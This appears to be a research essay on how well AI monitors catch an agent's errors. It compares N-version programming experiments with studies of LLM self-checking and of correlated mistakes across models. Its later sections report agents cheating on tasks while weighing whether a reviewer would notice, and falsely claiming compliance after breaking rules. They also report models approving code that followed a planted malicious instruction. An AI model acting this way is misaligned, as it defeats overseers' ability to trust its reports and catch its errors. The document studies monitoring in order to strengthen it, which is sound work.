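Variance may be easier to estimate for AI monitors than for conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues considered it practically impossible to measure for a new program, because many versions would have to be written separately. But a company can run 20 existing language models on the same forged invoice in a few minutes. However, Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that versions are drawn independently from a population, which isn't true of models trained on much of the same text.

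Measuring rare joint misses takes a lot of data. If two monitors never both miss in a sample of *n* of the agent's errors, the 95% upper limit on their joint miss rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.7%, the company would need around 430 errors with no joint misses. If the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, the company would have to check about 43,000 payments by hand to find that many errors.

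## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail separately

To find out how often an agent and its monitor fail together, a company needs hundreds of errors for which it knows the right answer. Joint failures are much easier to measure in ordinary programs, because a computer can run them on a million inputs and count every failure. Researchers began doing this in the 1980s to test N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification without contact. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Supporters expected different teams to make different mistakes, so that the majority would nearly always be right.

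### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision.

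The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities that an earlier project revealed in the specification. Every finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all the programs.

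Fifteen computers then ran the programs on a million random inputs. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, and calculated the chance that two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were unrelated:

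P(none fails) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs failed independently, there would be about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above that prediction, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

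Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, so version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs, and if the two had failed independently, it would probably have failed on none of the 323.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. The faults unique to one program were often slips, such as writing *y*[*i*] instead of *y*[*j*]. That slip caused only 1,297 failures in a million runs. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees and handled only one case.

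Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some coincident failures to apparently different errors, which occurred together because certain unusual inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. A credit note in a foreign currency might be such an input for an invoice agent. The agent could misread the sign while its monitor applied the wrong exchange rate, and the company would lose money.

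### Checks inside the program

Running several complete programs takes a lot of computation, but a designer can instead put checks inside one program. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) had 24 programmers write such checks. Each programmer first wrote checks from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code of an existing program. They are called "self checks" because the program checks itself as it runs. Since the programmers were checking an existing program, the closest equivalent for an agent is a second model that reviews the first one's work.

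Checks based on the specification alone were generally less effective than those checks combined with ones written after reading the code. This complicates the case for keeping a checker ignorant of the work it checks. A programmer who has read the code may pick up the author's assumptions, but also learns where the code is likely to go wrong. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because every programmer wrote the checks in the same order. It suggests giving a monitor two turns, one with only the invoice and the payment policy, and another with the agent's log.

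The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some good checks missed an error because they were in the wrong place. An invoice agent's harness would have the same problem if it verified the account number when the agent read the invoice, but the agent changed it later while preparing the payment.

Many checks also reported errors that did not exist. In a running system, a false alarm can itself cause a failure, for instance by restarting an agent halfway through a batch.

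The checks nevertheless found faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. A voter compares only final results, whereas a check inside the program can examine intermediate values. Suppose the invoice agent opens the wrong purchase order, but its total is the same as the right one's. Three models that vote on the final payment will agree that it is correct. A check on the order number will expose the mistake before it affects an invoice where the totals differ.

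### The dispute with Avizienis and colleagues

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, rejected the 1986 result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and that their own experiments had gone differently. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. The reply quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations.

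The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the programs in one of Kelly's experiments failed on 27%, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. The students had already tested their own programs, so the 200 acceptance tests were only an entry condition for the experiment. Knight and Leveson also cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

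Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Before acceptance, its teams found 82 faults, including only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can also make programs fail together. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Later tests of the accepted programs found five more faults, again including an identical pair, so shared faults may be more likely than other faults to survive testing.

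Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if each gave a different wrong answer. Joseph held that the system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. His definition better suits a system that can stop, such as an invoice agent whose harness can hold a payment when two models propose different account numbers. It suits a missile defence less well, because producing no answer is itself a failure there. The two definitions agree if the monitor only answers "approve" or "reject", because two wrong answers are then always the same.

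The researchers also disagreed about the length of the specification. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile program, and Avizienis and Lyu thought the larger task offered more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that the extra pages prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. A company writing instructions for an agent and its monitor faces the same choice. Detailed instructions are harder to misread, but they also lead both models through the same steps, including any wrong ones.

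Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. In a NASA-sponsored project, teams at four universities wrote 20 programs. A group that included Kelly ran these on about 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* found that both related and unrelated errors could cause coincident failures in a set of 20 redundant programs.

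Voting was still useful in the 1986 experiment. Majority voting among three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have failed on only about 0.1. Knight and Leveson claimed that calculations based on independence overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that the method doesn't work.

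### The same task 17 years later

Nobody had yet compared two development methods on the same task, as the critics' argument required. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) came closest. It compared NASA's 20 programs from 1985 with 34 that student teams in Hong Kong wrote in 2002. Both sets estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed.

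The NASA programs produced 21,173 coincident failures of two versions and 372 of three or more. The Hong Kong programs produced 57 in 100,000 tests, all involving two versions. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to a corrected specification, a cleaner development process and better training. These explanations are plausible, but the programming language, team size and country also changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

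The Hong Kong count of coincident failures is close to the roughly 62 that independence would predict. But only four of the 34 programs ever failed, and the total combines deviations in opposite directions. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, and another pair never did, compared with about 17 expected. Version 29, in the second pair, failed only under exceptional conditions, in which its partner rarely failed. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this kind of complementary weakness.

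Cai and colleagues overestimate the benefit of voting when they calculate that three voting versions are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as though each failing pair belonged to only one trio. Each pair belongs to 32 trios and forms a majority in all of them. Correcting this in their simplest estimate gives about 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs for a trio, against 139 for a single program, which is still a roughly 450-fold improvement.

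Some mistakes recurred across the 17 years. Programs had to reduce each sensor reading to 12 bits, but 11 of the NASA teams and four of the Hong Kong teams failed to do so. In both projects, the display module had the most shared faults, although it was one of the simplest parts and the specification described it clearly. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave it little attention. A company that gives its monitor only the difficult invoices could miss such faults.

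### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents worked from the original specification, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

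| Programmers | Programs tested | Inputs | Coincident failures if independent | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Virginia and California, 1980s | 27 | 1,000,000 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Students in Hong Kong, 2002 | 34 | 100,000 | 62 | 57 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 48 | 1,000,000 | 115 | 429 |

Most of the agents' failures came from one geometric check, in which the program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Agents using models from different developers made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

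Ron and colleagues report that majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain comes from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average single program fails about 173 times, so voting adds much less. Voting also doesn't remove a mistake that many agents share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the model, the language or the prompt makes failures more independent. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the benefit that independent failures would have given, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Varying the prompt made little difference, which is discouraging for a company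 that wants to create an independent monitor by telling the same model to act as a strict auditor, although writing a program is a different task from reviewing a payment.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that no combination of models beat the best single model. Their strongest pair solved 97% of the problems, while the better model of the pair solved 98% alone. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models may combine better. But programs can also fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same misconception about the layout of a grid.

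Pairing human-written programs with model-written ones seems more promising. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of programs that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were common, and had 14 models write programs for the same three tasks. They measured how much less often a pair fails together than one of its members fails alone. For one task, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, the improvement was 212-fold for two human programs, 119-fold for two model-written ones and 407-fold for one of each. On another task, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, a rare real example of negative covariance. The exact size of the highest figures means little because they depend on a few residual faults.

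### Students, small programs and known answers

Most of Knight and Leveson's students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people found much lower error rates, and suggests that using students explains the high rate in 1986. But even the student with the most experience of similar systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

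The programs in the 1986 experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that arise between the parts of a large system. Knight and Leveson thought this size was realistic, because few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. An invoice agent's payment call is a similarly small critical function, and a company could reserve its most compute-intensive checks for it.

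All these experiments also relied on a reference program or a set of known answers. A company can build either one for arithmetic and account numbers, but no reference program can verify whether an e-mail came from a supplier. The inputs were random or chosen by the researchers, so the results don't show how often programs fail together when a fraudster picks the inputs.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, testing cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. For critical aircraft systems, that reliability is at most one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years on a single machine.

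### Three findings to test on language models

Some evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that shared specifications cause shared faults. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity about angles in the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification. To test whether this happens with models, a company could have two people write its payment policy separately. It would then give an agent and its monitor either the same version or different ones, and compare how often both make the same error. If the rate hardly changes, the more likely cause is the difficulty of the invoices or the models' common training.

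Checks can add faults. To test for this, the company would need to run invoices that the agent already handles correctly, with and without the check, and count the payments that the check blocks, delays or causes the agent to change to a wrong amount. A test that contains only planted errors cannot reveal these faults.

**Checks and voting find different faults.** A suitable test would include runs where the agent takes a wrong step but still arrives at the right payment, and runs where every step looks normal but the payment is wrong. A group of models would vote on the final payment, and a separate check would read the tool calls. If each catches errors the other misses, the company has a reason to use some of its reserved compute for both.

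## Experiments in which a language model checks its own work

The simplest way to check an AI agent's work is to have the same model review it. This takes only another call to the model, with no second supplier or new rules. Researchers have tested self-checking since 2023, first on exam-style questions and more recently on agents' actions. How well it works depends on why the model was wrong. The model may have made a slip that it would correct in someone else's work, it may rate its own work too highly, or it may lack the knowledge to notice the mistake.

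### Reviews without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 could produce better answers on a second try, but it could not tell which answers to keep. Its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% when it reviewed its answers unaided, but rose to 89.7% when the researchers used the known answers to stop the reviews as soon as it was right.

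A review can therefore raise or lower accuracy. If a model is right on a share *a* of tasks, and its review fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, then

accuracy after review = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*

Self-checking can add little to the accuracy of an invoice agent that already gets 99% of payments right. If the review fixes half of the agent's errors, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but that gain disappears if the review also introduces an error into one of every 198 correct payments. The company can limit the damage by letting the review hold a payment but not change it, so a mistaken review only causes a delay.

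Newer models gain more from reviewing their work, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. Reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across types of reasoning task, reviews helped more where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. An agent reviewing its work on invoices should therefore be better at checking whether an amount matches the order than whether a supplier is genuine.

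Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, already review their work as they go. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reviews confirmed the existing answer, and generally under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many first answers were already right. The reviews took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

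Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on worked solutions that reached an answer between one and six times. Models trained on solutions that reached an answer six times scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions that reached one only once, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. This kind of training seems to improve the model's initial work more than its checking. A company that asks a reasoning model to recheck an invoice may mostly be paying for it to repeat a check it has already made.

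Self-checks may also become less effective as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes few shallow errors, so its remaining errors are harder to fix. The comparison is only suggestive, since it covers just a few models, including GPT-3.5. If the pattern holds more widely, it would confirm Littlewood's worry that β, the share of failures with a common cause, rises as components improve.

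### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. An example is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the necessary knowledge and fails to use it. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

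blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its success rate when an error is in its own answer rather than made by the user. For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time when the user makes the error and 21% of the time when the error is in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

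Tsui traces the gap to training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that almost never show an author noticing a mistake halfway through, whereas examples written by reasoning models often do. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. The blind spot is probably a minor problem for agents built on reasoning models.

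The headline figure also comes from errors that Tsui planted. In a separate test, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that share of their own uncorrected errors. They may have missed some of the rest for other reasons, but many are probably errors that they could not recognise in anyone's work.

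### Kinder ratings for its own actions

A monitor often has to rate an action rather than correct it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own code changes and other actions, both in the conversation where they had produced the work and in a new one, where the same work appeared in a user's message. In the new conversation, the models rated a working code change above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when they gave the rating in the same reply as the code.

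The effect on dangerous actions could be larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction when they rated it in the original conversation as in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the original one. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

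The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had just produced, and often disappeared when the work came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, still separated good code from bad 99% of the time when it rated GPT-5's code in a format that implied Sonnet had written it. A company that tests its self-check on invoices with planted mistakes could therefore measure excellent performance but find that the check works less well in use. The test needs to include errors the agent itself has made, both for this reason and because real errors fall disproportionately on hard invoices.

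Merely telling the model who wrote the code changed the average rating little, typically by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an effect of similar size in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list and then rate the selections. The average rating was 4.9 on a seven-point scale under the label "your own selection" and 4.5 under "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. That 0.4-point difference is about 7% of the scale, while half a point is 5% of the ten-point scale. Hiding the author is an easy precaution, but moving the check to a new conversation matters more.

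Many earlier studies reported self-preference, in which a model judging two answers favours its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether authorship caused this. They took cases where a judge had preferred its own worse answer and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. The judges often preferred the replacement too. About 90% of the measured self-preference came from judges' uncertainty on hard questions, and the rest from authorship. Chae and colleagues found that, after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference disappeared when the models did not know who had made a selection.

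Disguising the author's style reduces a judge's bias toward its own answers only up to a point. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, and the judge chose its own wrong answers less often. They then had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. The bias grew, though they had expected it to shrink further. With no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was the wrong one it had given before.

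### Errors that come from a wrong belief

A false assumption that causes a model's error can also make the model miss that error when it checks its work. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) identifies such errors by asking the model the same question 15 more times, with some randomness in its answers. It calls an error self-consistent if every answer has the same wrong meaning. One-off slips usually change or disappear when the model tries again. A company could run this test on its agent's past mistakes to learn which ones a repeated self-check might have caught.

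The clearest measurements come from tests on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about scans and then judge the answers in a fresh context with the author hidden. On average, the models approved 71% of wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would approve an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. Those ratios imply that a model that approves 60% of another model's errors would approve 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own.

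Shared beliefs and shared ways of reading an image probably explain the difference in these experiments, since neither the conversation nor a label can. Solving the problem again doesn't remove them. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answers, the models repeated 79% of their wrong answers in the same or a compatible form. A company that compared two attempts by the same model would have flagged at most 21% of those errors. The six models are small, and the difference may be smaller for stronger ones, but the same mechanism could affect any model that reads an unfamiliar document.

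A model that detects an error in its answer may still be unable to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on one objective task, so they had some ability to detect errors. But three older models that were told which answers were wrong corrected only 17%, 17% and 37% of them, while random guessing would have corrected 33%. This favours using self-checks to flag errors rather than to correct them.

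### Fresh contexts, searches for faults and outside evidence

A fresh context removes the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but its practical benefit is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed. Song scored each review on a scale that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. Only the difference between the new-session review and the second review in the original session was statistically reliable. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment may understate the benefit for the model's own errors.

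A model can be far too confident in its own work even when it checks that work in a fresh context. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult tasks and had a separate agent running the same model estimate the chance that each solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, while 22% of its solutions worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61%, while 27% worked.

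Telling reviewers to look for bugs cut the share of failed solutions they rated at least 70% likely to work from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for good and bad solutions, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to improve at this, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

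Kaddour and colleagues also asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task, which is close to a continuous self-check. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, and the drop was similar whether the task later succeeded or failed. A harness that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore also stop runs that would have succeeded.

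Outside evidence can help when another opinion from the same model can't. The known answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment were perfect evidence, which no company has for a live payment. Test results, goods receipts and supplier records are less complete, but they can still contradict the model's answer. Dubey's check worked this way, recomputing an agent's total from tool results.

Jin and colleagues got more independent evidence from the same model by turning a disagreement between two answers into one narrow question about the image. The model answers that question in a fresh context that contains neither answer, and a final step determines which answer the observation supports. This reduced the approval of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without access to the proposed answer. For an invoice, the model could read the account number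 from the supplier file in a separate call that doesn't include the payment, and ordinary code could then compare that number with the one on the payment. That would expose a misread number, but not a supplier file that a fraudster had already changed.

### Training an agent to report on itself

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that nearly every agent that cheated on its task knew what it was doing. About a third described their approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and about a third considered whether a reviewer would notice. An honest report from such an agent would reveal the problem with little extra compute.

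Agents don't reliably tell users about conflicts in their tasks or corrections to their work. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions on tasks where the specification contradicted a test. Agents that followed the rules told the user about the conflict in about 83% of cases, compared with about 51% for agents that cheated. Observing a model's habits is also more reliable than asking the model about them. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of answers about how they present their corrections, but explicitly admitted them in only 22.9% of observed cases.

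The reliability of these reports also varies with the situation. *The Agent Knew* (2026) gives the share of false reports after an agent broke a rule despite having read the decisive fact. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) counts how often agents that had broken a rule claimed to have complied. Four models appear in both:

| Model | False reports in *The Agent Knew* | False claims of compliance in *Unfinished-Bench* |
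|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 5% | 12 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 9 of 20 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71% | 12 of 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 46% | 0 of 10 |

Gemma's reports on its own work seem honest in the first set of tasks and unreliable in the second, while the reverse is true of Qwen's. The samples in the second set are small and the definitions differ, but a company can't assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of task will hold for its invoices.

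In work from December 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate report, called a confession, after the main answer. It rewarded honesty in the confession independently of success at the task, so admitting misbehaviour need not reduce the model's reward for the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate at which these confessions miss misbehaviour as low. Khullar and colleagues class confessions among the methods that imply the model is judging its own work, so confessions may suffer from self-attribution bias unless the training removes it.

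*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a simpler method, based on 385 school-level questions written for the study. It presents each question once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and trains models to report honestly whether the answer was true. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training had not covered. That paper's own method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the agent works, so the training can't change how the agent does its job. But the extra weights still run on top of the agent's own, so the reports probably repeat the agent's false beliefs.

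Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If an invoice agent made ten wrong payments in 1,000 and falsely confessed to errors in 20% of the correct ones, a clerk would have to read 198 false confessions to find at most ten real ones.

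### Whether a self-check is a built-in test

A built-in test compares equipment's output with a response that its designers know to be correct. For example, a memory test writes a fixed pattern and reads it back. When a model reviews a live invoice, it has no such reference, so the same model supplies both the work and the standard for checking it. This is more like running two processor cores in lockstep, which detects a random error in one core but not a bug in the program that both run. A harness can also give the model old invoices with known answers before each batch. This is a true built-in test because the answers come from outside the model.

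Self-checks also detect a much smaller share of errors than the safety mechanisms in a car. In Song's experiment, reviews in a new session found 27% of all planted errors, including 48% of factual errors, 37% of contradictions and 19% of omissions. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, the lowest grade of diagnostic coverage is 60%. The planted errors were meant to be plausible, so simpler mistakes may be easier to find.

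Self-checking is a promising way to catch violations of instructions that the agent has lost track of. During a long run, for example, the agent may stop applying a payment limit that it read at the start. The harness can put that limit next to the proposed payment in a fresh context, and Stav and colleagues' results on explicit constraints suggest that a model would be good at comparing the two. Khullar and colleagues did not test long runs with many turns, so the size of the benefit for real agents is unclear.

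Repeating a self-check doesn't catch forgeries that the model believes every time. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 wrong payments come from slips and 40 from such forgeries. A self-check that catches half of the slips leaves 70 wrong payments. If each further check independently catches half of the remaining slips, the total falls to 55 and then to about 48, but never below 40.

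## Experiments in which separate models check an agent

A company that has reached the limits of self-checking can pay for a second model to check the agent. A model from another developer may catch errors that the agent repeats every time. It catches fewer if the two models make mistakes on the same cases or if both read the same false document.

### How often different models make the same mistake

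Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured shared mistakes by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For a third dataset, they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' errors with human ratings.

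Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

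Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. A company that upgrades its monitor may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match the agent's.

The 60% is not itself a miss rate. Suppose a monitor works out each payment for itself and approves the agent's version only if the two match. Then

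P(monitor misses | agent errs) = P(monitor errs | agent errs) × P(same wrong answer | both err)

If the monitor errs on half of the invoices that the agent gets wrong, and the two models give the same answer in 60% of those shared errors, the monitor misses 30% of the agent's errors. An invoice allows far more than three wrong answers, so accidental matches should be rarer than on questions with only three. But a forged account number gives both models the same wrong answer.

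Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right would agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity is about 0.47. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of this.

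Models also tend to favour similar models when judging answers. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Choosing a judge other than the agent's own model therefore removes only part of the problem. Both studies used exam-style questions and older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current agents.

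### What predicts shared mistakes

It would help a company to know which models fail together before it relies on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. If C is the compressed size of a text, the distance between responses *x* and *y* is

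(C(*x* and *y* together) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)) ÷ the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. Responses that share more structure compress to a smaller joint file, which makes the distance smaller. Length and choice of characters also affect compression, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones predicted. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity". It reflects how differently two models order and structure their text, but does not measure what happens inside them.

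Pairs with greater process diversity chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and for differences in meaning. The average correlation was modest, between −0.11 and −0.22 depending on how Tieman and Markou measured meaning, and it weakened when they used some other compression programs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once process diversity was held constant. Two monitors may therefore make comments on an invoice that differ greatly in meaning and still accept the same forgery.

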